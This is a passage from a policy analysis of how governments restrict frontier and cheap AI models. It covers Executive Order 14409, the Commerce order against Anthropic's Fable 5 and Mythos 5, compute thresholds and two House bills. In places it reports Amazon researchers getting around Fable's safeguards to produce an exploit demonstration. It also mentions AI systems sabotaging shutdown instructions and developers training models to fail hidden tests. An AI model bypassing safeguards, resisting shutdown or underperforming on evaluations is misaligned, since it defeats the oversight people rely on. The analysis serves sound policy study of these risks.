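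Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A commentary in Just Security argued that the president could not have created such a scheme without a statute anyway, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. But the clause restricts only what officials may do under section 3 and does not affect any power they have under other laws.

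The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model. The order left coverage entirely to the benchmark and the framework.

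### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished its AI framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. People briefed on those meetings told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

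The developer of a closed-source model keeps its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and lets people use the model only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open model and run it privately. The framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. It could thus treat two models with the same hacking ability in opposite ways because one developer published the weights. This difference may have a practical reason, since no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but that reason does not apply to a review before release. The Iranian bank in *Bank Mellat* won partly because the British Treasury could not justify this sort of difference in treatment.

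Whether a model like Luna is covered depends on what "state-of-the-art" means. If officials compare each model with the best one available, Luna is exempt once Sol exists, and every other cheap model probably will be too. If they mean a fixed score on the NSA's benchmark, Luna could be covered, and so could each cheap model after it, because abilities that are rare one year tend to be common the next. People briefed on the framework told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out. This supports the first reading, but it is about companies, and OpenAI is among the most advanced, so it's unclear how officials would treat a leading company's weakest product.

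A review would burden the developer of a cheap model. During the 30 days, the developer must limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would mostly delay finished products. OpenAI replaced Luna with GPT-6 Luna 75 days after Luna's general release, and a 30-day delay is long relative to that period.

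The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the executive order, the administration restricted two Anthropic models through a separate order. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend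 access*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both Mythos and Fable for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

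The concern began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. One of the eight was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had sold since October 2025 under its ordinary safety standard.

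Anthropic ran the comparison itself and stood to benefit from the result. But the list included two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which others could test, and the security expert Alex Stamos had reached a similar view of the Amazon research. If the comparison is right, Haiku 4.5 could produce the demonstrated behaviour for $1 per million input tokens, and the order left it on sale. To apply the same evidence consistently, officials would have had to restrict Haiku 4.5 and much of the market as well.

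The government's best answer is that the demonstration was a warning about Fable's safeguards. Fable had the same underlying abilities as Mythos, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, so a method that unlocked a harmless task might also have unlocked a dangerous one. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that no tester had found one that opened up a wide range of cyber abilities. The government's argument could justify a short pause to find out whether the method could unlock dangerous tasks. It does not justify restricting a model such as Haiku 4.5, which has no comparable abilities to unlock.

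Commerce's legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter used an "is informed" requirement, which lets the department confidentially tell an individual company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet it applied to all foreign nationals. It also treated access to the models as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code.

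Commerce could reply that a rival can distil some of a model's abilities from its answers. The *Review* found this unpersuasive because the same regulations exclude finished software from this rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from that software.

The letter named its targets but applied no published capability test or compute threshold, so other developers could not tell from it whether their own models would be next. Two weeks later, OpenAI complied with a request that had no legal force. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argued that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. No published account shows that this was why OpenAI agreed, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its two newest products overnight and had good reason to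 comply.

### Secrecy and the routes of challenge

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, have criticised the system in nearly the same words. Thierer called it a "de facto licensing regime", according to an August article in Fortune (2026). By September a coalition of groups from left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework, as Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Stan objected on competition grounds, because only the big companies had read the rules and officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

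Another objection is that the order makes the same party responsible for setting standards and verifying models, and that nobody outside has the expertise to catch errors. The Federation of American Scientists presented a proposal making this argument in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The proposal also noted that there are no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

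Errors are most likely for small models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard tasks and a model is covered if it succeeds at 50 or more. A flagship model with a true success rate of 80% will practically never be misclassified. A cheap model with a true success rate of 45% should not be covered, but it would reach 50 by luck in almost one test out of five. A second run, or an independent review of the first, would catch many of those mistakes.

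There are two good arguments for keeping the tests secret. First, a low score spares a developer a review, so a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. Publication can also spoil a test by accident, as may have happened with the public hacking challenges that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6. Second, if the NSA tests models on flaws that nobody else has found, publishing the test would reveal those flaws to attackers.

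Both arguments justify hiding the questions, but they do little to justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners or the length of the review. OpenAI publishes its indicative thresholds and human experts' scores for tests whose questions it keeps private, which shows that thresholds can be disclosed without the questions. Secrecy is also compatible with outside checking. Under the Federation's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, and some of these centres already do classified work.

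A developer who disagrees with a finding under Executive Order 14409 has few options. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. The developer can decline to take part, since the framework is voluntary, but the Fable episode shows that the government has other ways to act. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asked for a maximum review period, release by default when it ends, and a stated legal basis for any restriction beyond that period. Developers would then at least know when they could release a model if the government had not responded.

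A binding order such as the Commerce letter can be challenged in court. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release of technology. The government lifted the controls a week later, so even a strong case would have done little for people who had lost access in the meantime. Congress also made such cases harder by exempting most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Plaintiffs have to argue instead that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

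Ordinary users are in a weaker position than developers. Nobody has to notify them of a review, and they cannot see the evidence. A small business that wanted Luna in June could complain to OpenAI or to its representative in Congress. The cost C in the formula for weighing a restriction falls mostly on such users, and no one in the process is responsible for counting it.

### Training compute as a legal line

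Regulators began using training compute to decide which models to cover when nobody had reliable tests of dangerous ability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

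A common rule of thumb shows where small models stand. Training takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where C is here the training compute, N the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training data. A small model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of the EU line and less than a fiftieth of 10^26. To reach 10^26 with a model of that size, a developer would need over 800 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out some later training, which can add a good deal, but a small model has to be trained very heavily to cross either line.

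The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model exceptionally does not, and can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation. The EU's Code of Practice also lightens some duties for models that are as safe as ones already assessed. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A cheap model could therefore become subject to the heavier duties partly because it is popular.

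California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the same 10^26 threshold but also required that training cost over $100 million. To cover small models that inherit their abilities from large ones, it included any model distilled from such a model if the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including a $500 million revenue condition.

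These laws mostly require documents and reports. None of them holds back a model's release just because the model exceeds the threshold, so covering a model unnecessarily does far less harm than it would under a regime that can delay release.

### The two House bills

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would give the federal government clearer powers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers with over $50 million in revenue who spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for independent audits. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion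 in spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed outside body.

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have the burden of proof, and could then go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would have had to explain what risk it believed Fable posed.

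The bill comes close to a proportionality test in its definition of adequate safeguards, which are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Its treatment of marginal risk is less clear. A catastrophic risk must involve weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", which could exclude help that a rival's free model already gives. But a separate exclusion covers information available from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from rival models is not excluded. Under that interpretation, the bill ignores help that other models already give, as OpenAI's 2021 baseline does.

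The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, measures computing in dollars instead of operations. It covers systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Halving the rent would double the number of FLOP a developer could use before reaching $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year, considering what models can do and the burden on small businesses.

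This bill is mainly about AI systems that escape control. The Secretary could act once, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, or did something unintended that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The company would have to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, though the order would stay in force. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days.

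| Rule | How it selects models | Money condition | How a developer can contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber ability on a classified benchmark | None in the order | No right of challenge under the order |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Rebut the presumption, request reassessment, go to court |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Defend an enforcement case in court |
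| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and spending tiers for the heavier duties | Hearing, then court |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Over $100 million of computing | $500 million revenue from the technology | Petition, then appeals court |

Neither bill was close to becoming law in the autumn. LegiScan had recorded no action on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by early September beyond its referral to two committees. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (2026), an essay by Kristoffersen and Mailyn Fidler, still treated both bills as proposals on 1 October.

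Under either bill, the emergency powers would apply to Luna only if its training compute had exceeded the threshold. A developer can keep a small model's training compute low by training it from scratch on a flagship's answers, because the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute used to train the flagship. If the developer instead shrinks the flagship, the law could treat the result as a modification and count the flagship's training compute too. The law might therefore treat two equally capable small models differently because of how their developers made them.

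### The case for and against compute lines

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it more easily than most other measures, and it correlates with a model's ability. A compute threshold also spares small companies, since few can afford such large training runs. At the chip rental price assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so no developer would cross that threshold by accident. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to identify models that deserve a closer look and further tests, not to determine on its own what safeguards a model needs.

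Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), replied that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. One of her examples was Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released about seven months earlier with over twenty times as many parameters. By the rule of thumb, Llama had also used only about a fifth of the training compute. In September 2024, Newsom similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a 10^26 threshold. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but requires much less of developers.

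Developments since then have strengthened Hooker's argument. Models can become more capable after training by reasoning for longer, and none of the compute thresholds includes this extra computation. A model that reasons for a million tokens uses about a thousand times as much compute per answer as when it reasons for a thousand, but its training compute is the same. Better training methods also let developers get the same ability from less compute. If the amount required fell by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP to produce would take under 4 × 10^24 three years later, below even the EU threshold.

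A compute threshold can also cover too many models as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These are wide 90% intervals, so the forecast is quite uncertain. They also forecast that the number of newly covered models would grow each year. A fixed threshold that once covered a few flagship models would then cover many ordinary products, probably including some cheap tiers.

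A relative threshold would avoid this growth. Kumar and Manning estimated that a law covering only models whose training runs were at least a tenth the size of the largest so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. The workload would be steady, but because the threshold would rise with the largest run, a small model could match the most dangerous flagship model of two years earlier and still be exempt. This is acceptable if society has adapted by then, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such models can find. It is harder to accept in biology, where defences such as vaccines and screening improve slowly.

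The FRONTIER Act would let officials "increase" its threshold but not lower it, even though their reviews would have to consider more efficient training, which is a reason to lower it. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but officials could not cover a dangerous small model below 10^26 without going back to Congress.

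## Why small, cheap models cross the line

Between April 2025, when OpenAI set its High threshold, and Luna's release, the price of AI fell so fast that cheap models could do what only flagships could do before. Small models also reach the threshold because they learn from large ones, can reason for longer if the user pays for it, and have skills useful at work that overlap with those an attacker needs.

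### The falling price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on an exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold fall was much faster than the average rate, which would give about a 47-fold fall over 18 months.

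The same rate gives an estimate of how long a cheap tier takes to catch up with its flagship. Suppose a developer sells the cheap tier at 1/k of the flagship's price, and the price of any fixed ability falls r-fold a year. The cheap tier then reaches the flagship's present level after

t = 12 × ln k / ln r

months. Luna cost a fifth as much as Sol in June, so k is 5, and with r at 13 the wait is about 7.5 months. A tier at a tenth of the flagship's price needs about 11.

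It is uncertain how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. Roodman and Bye found that it falls fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches that score, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated the general rate at 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks that included software engineering.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait for a tier at a fifth of the price | Wait for a tier at a tenth of the price |
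|---|---|---|
| 75-fold at first, slowing evenly to 4.7-fold after two years | About 5 months | About 7 months |
| 13-fold throughout | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 5-fold throughout | 12 months | 17 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a tier at a fifth of the flagship's price catches up within a year. The estimates are based on the price of a token as a stand-in for the price of a task. If the small model needs twice as many tokens as the flagship did, its tasks cost two-fifths as much instead of a fifth, and at the 13-fold rate it catches up after a little more than four months. Some of the fall in prices may also come from companies selling below cost, as a reader commented on the article, but attackers pay those lower prices too.

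A bigger doubt is whether dangerous skills follow the general trend. Roodman's full study, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers mathematics, science and games of skill, but none of its benchmarks measures hacking or work on pathogens.

There is some direct evidence on how fast hacking skills get cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) dates from 23 April, and OpenAI previewed Terra 64 days later at half of GPT-5.5's price. Terra beat GPT-5.5 at capture-the-flag challenges and roughly equalled it on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. At the 13-fold rate, prices halve in a little over three months, so these skills became cheaper somewhat faster than average. However, this comparison covers only one pair of models, and OpenAI set both prices.

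The evidence on biology is more mixed. In May, OpenAI's everyday chat model, GPT-5.5 Instant, fell short of the expert-based threshold on TroubleshootingBench, the test of subtle errors in unpublished laboratory procedures. In August an updated Luna, which is smaller, passed it. Meanwhile, the flagships made little progress. Sol scored about the same as GPT-5.5 on two of the three biological design tests and lower on two of the four laboratory tests. Luna also scored 82.97% on the tacit-knowledge test in August, ahead of Sol. That test has only 60 questions, so the order means little, but the result suggests that cheap tiers have caught up on it partly because the flagships stopped improving. Sol still has a clear lead in hacking.

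### What small models learn from large ones

A developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, the developer adjusts the small model, the student, until its probabilities resemble those of the large model, the teacher. In mathematical terms, training minimises

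−Σ p(x) log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher gives 70% to one word, 25% to a second and 5% to a third, the student learns that the second word was nearly as good, which it could not learn from the finished text alone.

A simpler method is to have the teacher write out solutions to many problems, discard those that fail a check, and train the student on the rest. The student then skips most of the trial and error. A flagship model practising on a difficult bug might need fifty attempts before one works, but the student can train directly on the successful one. Even if the developer chose the problems to improve ordinary programming, the student will still pick up habits that help in finding flaws, such as tracing a crash back to its cause.

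OpenAI describes the training of Sol, Terra and Luna in a single passage of the system card. The passage does not mention distillation, so it is unclear whether Luna learned from Sol's output. According to OpenAI, all three were trained on the same kinds of data and learned to reason through reinforcement learning. When a developer improves a training method like this for its flagship, it can apply the improvement to its smaller models at little extra cost.

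Small models can also learn good behaviour from a shared training recipe. On difficult requests related to non-violent crime, Sol avoided forbidden answers 98.7% of the time and Luna 99.3%. OpenAI ran that test without its outer filters, so the result reflects the models' own training. These figures do not support the worry that cheap models combine a flagship's abilities with weaker restraint, although the test does not involve determined attackers.

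The small models fall furthest behind larger ones on long, complicated tasks. In a test where models had to finish a difficult task without overwriting someone else's data, Sol succeeded 44% of the time and Luna 32%. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant is weaker at hacking than the full GPT-5.5 because it performs poorly on long tasks. Attacking a well-defended network is a long task, so a small model will probably match an older flagship at finding a single flaw before it can match one at running a whole attack.

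### Buying ability with reasoning effort

Users can get better results from a small model by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI therefore reports many GPT-5.6 results as curves that plot score against the number of output tokens, which rises with reasoning effort. Each model has its own curve, and each point is one effort setting.

A reader can compare two models at equal effort by picking a number of tokens and seeing which curve is higher. Picking a score instead shows how many more tokens the weaker model needs to reach it. Suppose Sol reaches 40% on some test with 20,000 tokens per task and Luna needs 60,000. At the June prices for output, Sol costs 60 cents a task and Luna 36 cents, so Luna is cheaper for the same result. It stays cheaper until it needs five times as many tokens as Sol. But if Luna's curve flattens out at 30%, no amount of extra reasoning will get it to 40%.

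ExploitGym has 869 challenges based on known flaws. In each one, the model receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must turn these into an attack that runs unauthorised code on another machine. OpenAI reported that Luna, Terra and Sol all improved strongly as reasoning effort rose, but more reasoning did not close the gap between Luna and Sol. Luna performed near the level of the older GPT-5.4, Terra near GPT-5.5, and Sol above them all.

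An attacker can also spend money on repeated attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A small model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A flagship model that costs five times as much per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time would give the attacker only a 30% chance for the same money. Repeated attempts work for hacking because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in succeeded. In biology, a failed attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, and the person may not know which of five pieces of advice was right, so cheap attempts help much less.

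Even in hacking, repeated attempts don't always produce a success. OpenAI tests models in simulated networks that it calls cyber ranges, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) shows that the new Luna failed five of the 13 scenarios. A model with a 10% chance per trial would pass more than four times out of five, so Luna's chance was probably below 10% on most of the scenarios it failed. One of the five involves forging a trusted certificate, and every model in the comparison failed it.

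Reasoning effort also affects how fair a designation is. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) based the model's High designation in cybersecurity on tests at very high effort, though OpenAI runs the model at low effort. Testing at the highest setting makes sense when users can choose the setting, as software developers often can. It is harder to justify for a chat product if the company fixes the effort, because customers cannot easily use the ability that led to the designation.

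### Skills that attackers share with everyone else

To fix a bug in a browser, a programmer reproduces the crash, finds the code responsible and writes a patch. An attacker takes the same first two steps, then uses the flaw to take control of the program. A model trained to fix bugs well has therefore learned most of what an attacker does.

ExploitBench shows where maintaining software and attacking it begin to differ. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards credit for 16 steps arranged in five levels. At the bottom, the model only has to reach the faulty code or make it crash, as a maintainer would when checking a bug report, while at the top it has to run code of its own choosing. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which suggests that the final steps require a partly separate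 skill. A developer could perhaps train a small model for everyday programming without teaching it those steps.

Defenders need some of those steps as well. A security team with thousands of reported flaws has to know which ones an attacker could really use, and the surest way to find out is to build a working demonstration. OpenAI sells *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released in November 2026, to find and validate exploitable flaws and to develop fixes. Removing the attacking skill from every model would make such work harder. A restriction on only the cheapest tier would hinder defenders much less, since few people buy an everyday model to demonstrate attacks, though small firms that cannot afford a specialist model would lose something.

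OpenAI's biology tests for High mostly measure laboratory troubleshooting, which people developing vaccines need as much as people making weapons. Even in the tacit-knowledge test, many of the obstacles are likely to be practical ones that legitimate researchers also face. Some abilities are easier to separate from legitimate research. SecureBio found that a version of Sol without its safeguards could reliably identify a known way around a commercial program that screens DNA orders. Very few biologists need that ability, so a developer could suppress it with little loss to legitimate work.

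Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is therefore more likely to separate a harmful ability from useful ones if the harmful ability consists of particular facts and techniques than if it is a general skill. A direct test would compare two versions of the same small model, one trained with offensive-security material and one without, on both bug-fixing and exploitation. The GPT-5.6 results cannot replace this test. Sol, Terra and Luna rank in the same order on ordinary programming and on hacking, which could be because the skills overlap or because larger models are better at most things.

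### How Luna came to be High

OpenAI cited tests to justify Luna's cybersecurity designation, but the comparison with earlier models is just as important. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as High. On the capture-the-flag test, Luna scored above GPT-5.4 and below GPT-5.5. OpenAI could not consistently give Luna a lower designation than GPT-5.4 after Luna did better on the same test, whatever Luna's price.

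OpenAI built the test from challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex seldom solved, so it probably understates that model's ability. It may also understate the ability of its close successor, GPT-5.4, if the two have the same weaknesses. On ExploitGym, which has many more challenges, Luna and GPT-5.4 scored about the same.

The August version of Luna makes the case less tidy:

| Model | Designation in cybersecurity | Cyber-range scenarios passed |
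|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 10 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | High | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 12 of 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | High | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | High | 8 of 13 |

Luna passed the fewest scenarios, but only one fewer than GPT-5.4, a difference well within chance. Luna also fell below the indicative threshold for High on CVE-Bench, which tests straightforward web flaws. That result is harder to dismiss because of how OpenAI had interpreted its tests in May. OpenAI's review of past cyber incidents with severe harm had found that each one required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. CVE-Bench tests consistency. If all three skills are necessary, a model that falls below the threshold for one of them has not clearly shown High ability.

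OpenAI can answer that tests understate a model's ability, and that Luna needed to qualify for High by only one of the two routes. Luna's capture-the-flag result supports the route through finding and exploiting flaws. On balance, treating the August Luna as High is defensible as a precaution and consistent with how OpenAI treated GPT-5.4, but it is poorly supported as a finding about what the model would let an attacker do.

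OpenAI had designated a model by comparison before, when it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4. Designating models this way spreads errors, because if OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-5.4, it was also too cautious about the models it compared with GPT-5.4. OpenAI also leaned toward caution in biology, where it treated GPT-5.5 Instant as High even though the model failed two of the four tests for that level. Luna passed three, so it was very likely to be treated as High too.

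GPT-5.5 Instant seems to contradict OpenAI's July statement that smaller and faster members of a model family had never received a High designation before. Both cards use the same language about treating a model as High, so the explanation must be what OpenAI counts as a smaller member. OpenAI describes Instant models as a separate series, and in August it wrote that Luna did better than GPT-5.5 Instant on health questions "despite its smaller size". GPT-5.5 Instant was therefore larger than Luna, and OpenAI may have seen it as a fast chat model rather than one of the smaller tiers of a family. If so, the July statement is correct but easy to misunderstand, since a fast model for everyday chat had been High since 5 May.

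In August, the new versions of Sol and Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for everyday chat in ChatGPT. All three models are designated High. Anyone assessing the risk of giving Luna to free users should therefore compare it with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was already in ChatGPT before the June preview of GPT-5.6 began.

### A fixed threshold or a moving one

OpenAI's threshold for High is fixed, so as prices fall it covers more of what the company sells. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship in September, called it the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so that test can't measure further progress. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered both Astra and Sol, which was by then a tier below the flagship. It has a section on tests for Critical cyber ability but none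 on tests for High. OpenAI now appears to start from the assumption that such models reach High in cybersecurity, and the question of what to do about cheaper models is moving to the Critical threshold.

A fixed threshold has the advantage of measuring danger directly. If a certain ability would let a novice make a pathogen, it does so whether one model has it or fifty. But the case for restricting each new model weakens as more models cross the threshold, because blocked users have more alternatives and each restriction prevents less harm. The new model is also cheaper and probably has more users, so restricting it is a greater burden. In the formula, s and C rise together. For open models, the rule eventually becomes unenforceable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by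 a year or less.

The alternative is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one covering only models within six months of the best. The US government's unpublished framework may work this way. Such a rule would usually exempt a model like Luna, but the capability available without restriction would keep growing. An attacker with $1,000 who pays $1 an attempt gets 1,000 attempts today and, at the 13-fold rate, 13,000 a year from now. Each cheap model adds little to what was on sale the month before, so a regulator who looked only at marginal risk could approve every one of them and still allow a large increase in total risk.

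A regulator could instead let the threshold rise only when defences improve. In cybersecurity, it might rise once software makers have repaired the kinds of flaws that models at the old threshold can find. In biology, it might stay where it is until most DNA suppliers screen their orders reliably. The regulator would have to measure defences as carefully as developers now measure models, and decide in advance how much improvement is enough.

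## Checking whether the restriction reduces harm

A restriction on a cheap model does some good only if the people it stops do less damage with whatever they use instead. The suitability question is whether they do. For a model like Luna, the answer depends mainly on two quantities in the formula: H, the yearly harm from misuse that gets past ordinary filters, and s, the share of blocked misuse that continues by other means.

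### Estimating the harm and the substitution

Marginal-risk analysis is one way to estimate both. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues described a version for open models in 2024, and it works equally well for a small closed model. The analyst names a threat and an attacker, lists what that attacker can already use, and measures the difference the new model makes.

An estimate of harm reduction should specify the attacker, because an estimate for "cyberattacks" in general would combine attackers with different needs and describe none of them accurately. A gang that scans thousands of small firms for outdated software wants a cheap model that is good at simple break-ins. A state team that spends months on one bank needs a model that can sustain a long attack, and hardly cares about the price.

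For a single threat, H is the number of attempts a year, times the share that succeed, times the average loss. If criminals make 2,000 attempts a year with a cheap model, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000, H is $20 million a year. A developer could estimate the number of attempts from the accounts it catches and how often its filters miss its own test attacks. It could get a rough success rate from tests on simulated networks, and the average loss from insurance claims.

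Substitution has two parts:

s = w × v

Here w is the share of blocked misuse whose perpetrators switch to a substitute, and v is the damage they do with it as a fraction of what they would have done with the restricted model. A tester can measure v by giving both models the same attacks and budget. If the restricted model completes 40 attacks and the substitute completes 34 of those and no others, v is 0.85. If nine in ten attackers switch, s is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and a gate that blocks half of the $20 million of misuse prevents about $2.4 million of harm a year. A gate that blocked all of the misuse for thirteen days, the length of the gate around GPT-5.6, would prevent less than $170,000.

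The estimate of w is the weakest, because a developer that bans a criminal rarely learns what the criminal does next. The value of v can also exceed 1. If the substitute has no filters or monitoring, attackers may do more damage after they switch, in which case the restriction increases harm.

### How far free models lag behind

Open-weight models are the obvious substitutes, since attackers can remove their safeguards and run them unobserved. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks.

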